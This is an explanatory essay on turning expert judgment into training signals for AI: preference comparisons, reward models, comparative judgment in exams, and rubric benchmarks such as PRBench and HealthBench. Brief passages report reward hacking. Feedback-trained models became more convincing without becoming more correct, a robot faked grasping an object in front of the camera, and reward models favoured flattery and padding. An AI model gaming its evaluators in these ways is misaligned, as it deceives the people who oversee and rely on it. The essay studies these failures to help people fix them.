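In April 2026, Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to teach AI agents office tasks. Meta said it would not use the data for performance reviews. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* reports that staff could not opt out, and that they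 agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that his employees were smarter on average than the people Meta could otherwise hire for such tasks. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the tracking programme, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tracking software's logs and alleged that it was also recording clipboard contents and code changes. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* reports that Meta's managers disputed this.

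Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and let some, including people who handle sensitive material, apply for exemptions, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*. These concessions protect privacy but leave systematic gaps in the data. For example, work on confidential cases may require the most judgment but be the least likely to be recorded.

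On 22 June 2026, Anna Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was halting the programme after sensitive data became visible to the whole company. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* described it as suspended. American employers can generally monitor staff if they give notice, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*. Legal experts cited by The Decoder, including Valerio De Stefano of York University, warn that the same practice would probably break European data protection law.

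## Comparing outputs without giving reasons

With recordings, the developer has to work out what an expert's behaviour meant. In a preference comparison, the expert reads two outputs and picks the better one, and neither she nor the developer has to know how she made the choice.

The method is much older than AI. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago every pair from a list of 19 crimes and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. The students didn't have to say what makes a crime serious or give any crime a number. Thurstone used the proportions of their choices to place all 19 on a numerical scale, with vagrancy at the bottom and homicide and rape at the top.

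### From choices to scores

Thurstone assumed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, varying around an average. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. When people judge which of two crimes is more serious, their choices will split almost evenly if the crimes are about equally serious, but nearly everyone will choose the same one if it is far worse. The split therefore shows how far apart the two crimes are in seriousness.

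Most reward models use a simpler version that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), where a and b are their scores. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C in 75%. Each difference in score is then log 3, or about 1.1, so A scores about 2.2 above C. The model therefore predicts odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 that A beats C, or a 90% win rate, although nobody has compared the two. (Thurstone's normal curve gives 91%.) If raters then compared A with C and A won only 60% of the time, a single scale would not describe their choices. They might, for instance, be judging that pair by a different criterion.

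Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the others, but not necessarily good.

A reward model calculates a score r(x, y) from the text of a request x and an answer y. Training adjusts it to minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, w) − r(x, l))))],

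where w is the answer the rater chose and l is the one she rejected. The expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice she made, so this is the same logarithmic penalty as in behavioural cloning. If the model gave A a 90% chance of beating C but she chose C, the comparison adds 2.3 to the sum, and training moves the two scores closer together.

Because the score depends on the text, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared. If a doctor keeps rejecting answers that would frighten a patient, training can pick up what the wording of those answers has in common, even if she has never noticed it herself. But this works only if she sees pairs in which one answer is more frightening than the other, because otherwise her choices contain no information about that preference.

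### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first clearly demonstrated that comparisons could teach a complex skill to a modern learning system. Earlier systems had also learned from comparisons, but mostly on much simpler tasks. In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that came closer to a backflip. The person could also call the clips equal or skip the pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot practised to raise the score the model gave it, and the next clips came from the robot's latest attempts.

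OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand. Their formula mainly rewarded backward rotation, with extra terms for height and other movements. The robot trained on it could do a backflip, but it was "a lot less elegant". The researchers made the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves, so this is a striking example but not a controlled test.

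Contractors who did not know the method supplied the comparisons for most of the other tasks, taking three to five seconds per comparison. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which gave the system useful information that the game's own score left out. A system trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm, because the second system rarely passed a car by chance and so had little to learn from.

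The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, a system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes played endless rallies. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the reward model trained on the early clips captured only part of the goal.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, though they reported no measurement of this. They tested comparisons against scores as training data, with a program supplying perfect answers of both kinds. The reward model learned much better from comparisons on the simulated robots, but neither kind was consistently better on the Atari games.

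### Comparative judgment in education

Examiners have tested the method, which they call comparative judgment, on work closer to an expert's. They use it for essays, design projects and other work whose quality is hard to set out in a marking scheme. The British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed it as an alternative to marking in 2004. He argued that judging the whole work is sometimes better than adding up "micro-judgements" of its parts. Adding them up tends to make marks more consistent but less relevant to the skill, according to *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012).

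For *The problem of assessing problem solving*, Jones and Inglis (2015) commissioned exam writers to produce a mathematics paper of open-ended problems and told them not to think about marking. After 750 pupils had taken it, 15 judges compared whole scripts in pairs and chose the "most mathematically able" pupil in each pair. They made 3,607 comparisons, so each script appeared in about ten. Five other judges compared 250 of the scripts, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the first group's.

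An exam writer also produced a 16-page marking scheme for the paper, and very experienced teachers used it to mark the scripts. Two independent sets of marks had a correlation of 0.91, so marking was slightly more consistent than comparative judging, even though the paper was designed to be hard to mark. But the judges had less experience on average and much less time. They were paid on the assumption that they would make 50 comparisons an hour, or one pair of 11-page scripts every 72 seconds. The scores from their comparisons matched the pupils' predicted grades about as well as the marks did (0.71 against 0.72).

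The reliability of such scores depends largely on how many comparisons each piece of work appears in. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments and concluded that each piece needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores contain no random error. Since every comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

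*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons per piece were generally enough for reliable scores. The median reliability was 0.91 on the usual measure, which estimates error from the fitted scores. It was 0.79 on a stricter measure, which splits the judges into two random groups and correlates the groups' scores. The stricter figure is probably too low, because each group has only half the data. Judges also agree less about some skills and tastes. When members of the public compared coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per sample.

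Several experiments have tested whether people judge better when they compare items than when they assess each one separately. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), online workers were right 73% of the time when they sorted students' short answers into categories, and 86% when they compared the same answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people were faster and agreed more when they compared image captions than when they rated them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that comparison had an advantage over rubrics when lawyers were the judges. Comparing also removes differences in severity between judges, as *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* (2022) points out. A teacher who gives every essay two marks fewer than her colleagues will still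 choose the same essay from each pair.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* suggests that comparative judgment may owe a lot of its reliability in exam studies to the number of judgments. Several people usually see each piece of work, and a statistical model combines their decisions. When the researchers applied the same model to ordinary marks, with the same number of judgments per script, the scores were as good or perhaps better. AI developers often collect only one judgment per pair of answers and rely on the reward model to find patterns across many requests, so they cannot assume that the exam figures apply to their data.

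Leaving out the reasons is also a problem in schools. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) notes that a teacher may want to know how a pupil's work got its score, so that she can change her teaching or challenge the result. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) adds that comparative judgement is spreading to high-stakes tests despite relatively little research on it.

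### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many people can recognise good work that they could not produce. Hugo Touvron and his colleagues at Meta relied on this in 2023 when they trained Llama 2, a family of language models, with more than a million comparisons. They observed that the answers their annotators wrote varied widely, and that a model trained on those answers also learned from the worst of them and could not be expected to write better than the best annotators. They thought people were "arguably" more consistent when comparing two answers, and noted that people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art. These were observations from a large project, which did not include an experiment in which the same people both wrote and compared answers.

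In 2020 OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that people preferred summaries from its comparison-trained models to those the original posters had written. Its model with 1.3 billion parameters also beat a model about nine times as large that had learned only from human-written summaries. Comparisons thus helped the models produce summaries that raters thought were better than the written examples. But ordinary internet users had written those examples to summarise their own posts, so the result doesn't show that a model can surpass skilled writers in this way.

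Choosing well can also require relevant expertise. Whitehouse and Pollitt found evidence that judges of geography essays needed to be teaching at the level they were judging. A rater who could not have written a legal argument may see that it is clear but miss that it relies on an overturned case.

### Learning the wrong reason

A comparison does not show which difference between two answers made the rater prefer one. Suppose a doctor always prefers the more thorough answer, and in 90 of 100 pairs that answer is also the longer one. A reward model that only counts words will predict 90% of her choices. During reinforcement learning, the language model can easily raise its score by adding useless words, which makes its answers worse.

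The raters who compared summaries for OpenAI tended to prefer longer ones, so the models learned to write the longest summaries they could. Raters preferred one model's summaries to the human-written ones in 70% of comparisons, which fell to 65% when the researchers controlled for length. Length therefore explained some of the model's advantage but not most of it.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to write more assertively or more cautiously, then asked online workers to mark the errors. A careful expert check showed that the workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Hosking and his colleagues also found signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. If so, the training also makes errors harder for later raters to notice.

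Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured that danger in 2024. They trained models on human feedback and gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to check each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. OpenAI reported a similar problem in 2017 with a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

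A reward model can also exaggerate a preference that people barely have. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer or more flattering, or to add lists or jargon. Reward models and other AI judges preferred the altered version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from most people's in about 40% of cases.

Experienced judges have these habits too. Jones and Inglis surveyed 13 of their judges, who seemed as impressed by well-structured presentation as by correct mathematical notation. One admitted finding it hard not to be negative towards pupils who had written rude comments about the questions. These are the judges' own accounts of what influenced them, so they may be incomplete.

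### When disagreement looks like indifference

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, even when the raters want different things. Suppose 100 doctors compare a brief answer with a detailed one. The 50 who work in emergency departments choose the brief answer 90% of the time, and the 50 who treat long-term illness choose the detailed one 90% of the time. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives them the same score, as it would if all 100 doctors had chosen at random.

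If 60 of the doctors worked in emergency departments, the brief answer would win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. The difference in score is 2.2 in favour of the brief answer for the emergency doctors and 2.2 against it for the others, but the combined comparisons would give a difference of log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.3, as if every doctor slightly preferred the brief answer. Reinforcement learning would then favour brief answers for all patients, including those whose doctors strongly prefer detail.

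Asking the same doctors again can show whether they choose at random or favour one answer. A doctor who chooses at random between two answers will repeat her first choice 50% of the time. A doctor who favours one answer 90% of the time will repeat her choice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. The developer should leave enough time between the questions for her to forget her first choice.

If the developer knows which doctors belong to which group, the simplest remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model for cases where the groups are unknown. It predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and an unusually wide range suggests that raters are applying different criteria. When they tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the predicted ranges revealed the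 conflict. Using these ranges also made the reward model less likely to score a harmful answer above a safe one when the request was designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

### Getting more from each comparison

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is most informative when both items are equally likely to win. It provides p(1 − p) of information about the difference between their scores, where p is the probability that the first item wins. An even contest therefore provides 0.25, while one with a 90% favourite provides only 0.09, so a developer can learn more by avoiding pairs with an obvious winner. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose each new pair, aim to reach the same reliability with fewer judgments.

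The gains from adaptive pairing are easy to overstate. Whitehouse and Pollitt used an adaptive method on 564 essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) also reported 0.97 with an adaptive method, but 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. If an essay wins its first comparisons by luck, an adaptive method then pairs it mostly with other winners and rarely with the weaker essays that might have beaten it. This spreads the scores out, and the reliability formula treats the extra spread as real differences in quality. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

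Christiano and colleagues chose pairs differently. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Models can also disagree about a pair because the clips are confusing, and then a person's answer won't help much.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer adds information with little extra effort. The Llama 2 annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". When calculating the loss, Touvron and his colleagues subtracted a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, so that a stronger preference required a larger difference. This raised the share of choices that the model predicted correctly only from 62.5% to 63.0%. The labels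 were more useful for showing where the reward model could be trusted. It predicted about 80% of the choices marked "significantly better" but only about 55% of those with a negligible difference. Strength ratings are also affected by differences in raters' severity, since one rater's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better".

A rater can also mark the passage that decided her choice, which leaves the reward model far fewer possible reasons to consider. CH-Wang and colleagues found in an experiment that marking passages can work better than ordinary comparisons. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 by asking people to mark irrelevant, incorrect and incomplete parts of long answers. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, and the resulting language model made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences.

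The marked passage may not be the real cause of her choice, so the developer should test it with a controlled edit, like any other stated reason. Similar edits can also reduce a reward model's reliance on a surface cue that the developer already suspects. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which the longer, vaguer or more flattering version lost. This reduced how often their reward model disagreed with most people from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. The method works only for cues that someone has thought of, so a developer would still need new comparisons to find the rest.

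## Writing expert judgment down as rubrics

A reward model trained on comparisons gives each answer a score, but a developer cannot look inside the model to see whether the score came from sound advice or from length. A rubric lists the criteria used for scoring, so if a doctor disagrees with a score, the developer can find the criterion that produced it and correct it. The developer can also use the rubric on next year's model without hiring the doctor again, and a language model can do the scoring.

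Rubrics can help even where a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that in mathematics, checking the final answer gives no information about the reasoning behind it, whereas a rubric can deduct points for a step that makes no sense.

### Making and scoring a rubric

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at the data broker Scale AI built *PRBench*, a public test of legal and financial advice, and describe in unusual detail how professionals wrote its rubrics. A professional first writes a question of the kind she or her clients would ask, then lists 10 to 30 criteria for a good reply. She assigns each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and a whole-number weight within that level's range. The weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. A second professional reviews and edits the list,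 and a program checks that the criteria follow the project's writing rules.

Suppose a freelance designer asks what to do about a client who is 60 days late in paying. A lawyer might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to check the payment terms in the contract | +9 |
| Recommends a written demand with a deadline | +6 |
| Mentions small claims court | +3 |
| Advises the user to threaten to publish the client's files | −8 |

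A chatbot replies: "Write to the client and demand payment within 14 days. If that fails, you can go to a small claims court." This earns 6 + 3 = 9 points. PRBench divides the points by the sum of the positive weights, here 18, so the answer scores 0.5. If the chatbot had also recommended the threat, the score would have been (9 − 8)/18, or about 0.06. In general, the score is

s = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ),

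where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not.

### HealthBench and PRBench

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and his colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, scores answers in the same way on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. They wrote most of these for a single conversation each. Another 34 "consensus" criteria cover recurring situations, such as emergencies, and OpenAI used them only where physicians agreed that they fit. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for weighting one criterion above another, so standards may differ between conversations.

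PRBench is smaller, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals in law and finance. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. Experts who had not written the tasks reviewed the criteria and agreed that 93.9% were well constructed, accurate and relevant. A rubric has nearly 18 criteria on average, so another expert would reject about one in a typical rubric. The reviewers judged only the listed criteria, so the figure does not measure how many important ones were missing.

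Both projects use a language model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI tested HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians using macro-F1, which measures accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would be right in 77% of cases but score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707.

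OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is a low standard, because physicians split on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. Two people who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would split on about 35%. On 52 cases from the same data, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that model graders did slightly worse than physicians, scoring 0.667 to 0.674 against 0.728. OpenAI's test also covered only the 34 consensus criteria. In the HealthBench material that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation.

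For PRBench, two experts and several models graded the same answers to 101 tasks. Akyürek and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.589 between the experts and an average of 0.603 between an expert and o4-mini, the model they chose. This suggests that o4-mini applies a PRBench rubric about as an expert would. But the experts also used the rubric, so the result does not show that they would have judged the answers the same way without it.

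### What yes-or-no criteria filter out

PRBench requires every criterion to be either true or false of an answer, and objective enough that most readers would agree on which it is. Each criterion must also test only one thing and contain all the information needed to apply it. These rules let a cheap model do the grading.

An expert can still put a great deal of knowledge into such a criterion. One of PRBench's examples deducts points for discussing section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. Few readers would know it is irrelevant, but anyone can check whether the answer discusses it. However, the rules exclude judgments that take expertise to apply. The designer's lawyer, for example, may want a letter firm enough to get the money and friendly enough to keep the client. She would recognise such a letter, but most readers might not agree on which letters qualify, so she has to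 leave the criterion out or replace it with something easier to check, such as "thanks the client for past work".

Adding up separate points also ignores how one part of an answer depends on another. If the contract gives the client 90 days to pay, advice to demand the money after 60 days is bad. The chatbot's answer still earned 6 points for the demand, because the rubric cannot make those points conditional on reading the contract.

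Experts can capture some differences of degree by setting thresholds, but only crudely. A sample PRBench rubric on managing a bank's cash in a crisis gives 10 points for "at least 3 numerical early warning triggers", so a response with two excellent triggers gets no points for that criterion, while one with three mediocre triggers gets all 10. Another criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps in a list, which seems to break the project's rule against bundling several requirements into one criterion.

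This filtering also makes the 93.9% higher than it would otherwise be. The reviewers saw the criteria only after the experts and editors had finished with them, so they could not disagree about anything an expert had noticed but could not phrase as a yes-or-no question.

### Using a rubric as a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Scale AI, used rubric scores to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, basing each on a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, and another model scored them against the rubric. Training made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely.

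The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, the grader checked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall. Training with it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on a grader's ratings without a rubric. Similar training on science questions brought a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is in some ways more convincing because GPQA-Diamond, unlike HealthBench, isn't scored with rubrics.

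In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' rubrics with model-written ones.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating after seeing the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
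| Model-written rubrics based on the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though physicians had also written the test's criteria. The 1.1-point difference is probably noise, since what appears to be the same kind of model-written rubric scored 37.2% in another comparison in the paper. But the model needed the reference answers to write rubrics this good. Without them, its rubrics beat the best rubric-free method by only 0.3 points, which the paper wrongly treats as a significant gain. So expert knowledge still seems to have mattered, although it could come from a reference answer instead of a list of criteria.

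A rubric based on a single answer also rewards that answer's particular choices. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Of the 22 positive points, 5 are for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, as the reference answer did. A model that makes a good case for another dose doesn't get those 5 points, so training will steer it away from making that case.

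### Criteria that change during grading

An expert who writes a rubric in advance has to imagine the answers it will be used on. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers set up automatic tests for a model's output. In most cases the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers edited. The developers then marked some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the tests that best matched their marks.

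Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they went along. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. Two developers began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike".

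Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading is also how they find out what their criteria are. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria fully in advance. A study of nine people working for about an hour cannot establish that for every task, but drift appeared even in this simple one, and professional advice gives people many more ways to be surprised.

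Drift can also make a rubric worse. The two developers who relaxed their rule may have realised it was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. A developer can guard against this by recording the reason for each change and regrading earlier outputs. The outputs also keep changing during training, so a rubric that covered the first model's faults may miss those of later versions. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons for much the same reason.

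In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the Australian education researcher D. Royce Sadler noted that a teacher can find a piece of work brilliant even though its scores on the individual criteria add up to an ordinary grade, or the reverse. He argued that no list can contain every relevant criterion, because some occur to teachers only when they judge a particular piece of work.

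For *Mark my words* (2011), Sue Bloxham, Pete Boyd and Susan Orr asked 12 lecturers at British universities to think aloud while marking students' assignments. The lecturers mostly judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did tended to use them to check, adjust or justify a mark they already had in mind. Some may have known the criteria too well to mention them, since people thinking aloud leave out whatever has become automatic.

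If AI raters work in this way, an expert's rubric scores may contain more of her judgment than the rubric does. She can score one criterion generously because the answer as a whole deserves it. A model that takes over the scoring has only the criteria, so it may lose part of what made her scores good even if it follows the rubric perfectly.

### Finding faults in a rubric

Developers have usually judged a rubric by the model they trained with it, which is a slow and expensive way to find a badly worded criterion. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the rubric itself. Experts criticised 85 rubrics over four rounds, and the researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, sorted the criticisms into nine types of fault. The examples in the table are based on theirs.

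| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | Points for a "clear" summary, with no explanation of "clear" |
| No means of checking | Points for correct invoice totals, but no list of the totals |
| Bundled requirements | One item for a summary that is clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criterion | The task sets a length of 200 words, but no item covers length |
| Too rigid | Only one software library counts, though others would work |
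| Redundancy | Three separate items for clear writing |
| Easy to game | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Wrong objective | A haiku about winter needs five academic citations |
| Wrong weights | A memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for its recommendation |

They then introduced these faults into 60 rubrics written by experts and measured 17 properties of each damaged version, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task. A simple statistical model used the changes in these measurements to identify which of eight faults had been introduced, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked to name the fault. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the statistical model used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude was given only the damaged rubric. A developer with a faulty rubric does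 not have a perfect original to compare it with.

Some measurements can also mislead. Merging several criteria into one made a rubric seem more relevant because the combined criterion touched on more of the task, even though it was harder to score fairly. Aich and colleagues warn that a program rewarded for the relevance of its rubrics would learn to merge criteria in this way.

Their most surprising claim is that 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could assess had their weights backwards, giving more points to less essential criteria. But the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was GPT-5.5 playing five characters, so the finding shows only that GPT-5.5 and the experts disagreed about what matters. An expert may give a seemingly minor requirement a lot of weight because she has seen what happens when people ignore it. Changing her weights to match the panel would then remove the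 knowledge she was hired for. Human specialists in the same field would have to review those 10 rubrics to settle which side was right.

### The case for better rubrics

Defenders of rubrics can accept most of these criticisms and answer that experts should write better rubrics. When an expert thinks a high-scoring answer is poor, she can look for the missing criterion and add it, much as the Sydney pathologists added exceptions to their rules. Developers can also use a model to search people's past preferences for criteria that nobody has listed. On this view, a rubric is never complete but keeps improving, and everyone can see what has changed.

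*GAPS* proposes to replace individual opinion with criteria that a program derives from medical guidelines, so that a reviewer can trace each criterion to its evidence. This would address unexplained weights and personal quirks, but it would capture little tacit knowledge, because guidelines contain only what the profession has already written down.

Clearer wording of criteria may do little to reduce disagreement between raters. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether HealthBench's physicians disagreed. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real uncertainty in medicine made no difference. Developers should therefore probably fix the questions before rewriting the criteria, although missing information accounted for only about 3% and most of the variation remained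 unexplained.

Some of that disagreement may come from physicians who apply standards they have never put into words, and some from physicians who would decide differently on another day. As with comparisons, asking them again later would help separate the two causes. If a physician repeats a decision her colleagues reject, an interviewer can show her the answer and try to find out what she sees in it.

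## Inferring unstated criteria from what experts do

A physician who is asked why she keeps making a judgment that her colleagues reject may not give the real reason. A researcher can also collect many of her judgments and fit a model that predicts them. If the model predicts well, it is evidence of what she responds to, whether or not she could have said so. Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to sequences of actions. Psychologists have applied it to single judgments since the mid-twentieth century, using little more than a weighted sum. Language models can now write out the inferred criteria in ordinary sentences.

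### Fitting weights to an expert's judgments

Policy capturing means fitting a statistical model to a person's judgments to find which cues they in fact use. The usual model is linear:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where ŷ is the predicted judgment, x₁ to xₖ are the cues, such as a patient's age and temperature, and b₁ to bₖ are their weights. Least squares picks the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the expert's judgments.

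In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman compared weights fitted in this way with the weights people thought they were using. He asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance, then calculated each cue's share in the fitted model. If cues and judgments are measured in standard deviations, a cue's share is bᵢrᵢ/R², where bᵢ is its fitted weight, rᵢ is its correlation with the judgments and R² is the proportion of the variance in the judgments that the model explains. Suppose a doctor rating how urgently patients need to be seen gives temperature 25 of her 100 points. If temperature has a fitted weight of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.7 with her ratings, and R² is 0.64, its share is 0.42/0.64, or about 66%, compared with the 25% she gave it.

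Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971 and found that people commonly relied heavily on a few cues, but underestimated how much weight they gave those cues and overestimated how much they gave minor ones. Slovic and two other colleagues also studied 13 stockbrokers and found that those with more experience tended to describe their own weights less accurately, though the sample is too small to establish this.

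These comparisons may understate how well people know their own judgment. Dividing 100 points is an unfamiliar task, and Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge in an experiment on rental homes and films. The fitted weights are also only estimates. If two cues nearly always rise and fall together, very different weights predict the judgments about equally well. A researcher can invent cases in which the cues vary independently, but the expert may then be judging patients unlike any she has met. Hoffman himself warned that a model can predict judgments without following the same steps as the judge.

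### Why a model can beat the expert it copies

A model that has learned only from an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. He fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' diagnoses. On average, the models' predictions agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists' judgments did.

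The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected several such results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The table gives two of them as correlations with the true outcome. For the last two columns, Dawes either chose the weights at random, except for their sign, or made them all equal, without fitting them to anything.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
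|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A model can beat its judge because it drops her inconsistency. She may rate the same patient differently when she is tired, but the model always gives the same answer to the same cues. To see when this helps, split each judgment into the model's prediction and a remainder. If R is the correlation between the judge and her model, then

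r(judge) = R × r(model) + √(1 − R²) × r(remainder),

where each r is a correlation with the true outcome. Suppose R is 0.8 and the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.5. If the remainder is pure noise, the judge's correlation is only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To match the model, her remainder would need a correlation of about 0.17 with the outcome, since 0.6 × 0.17 makes up the missing 0.1.

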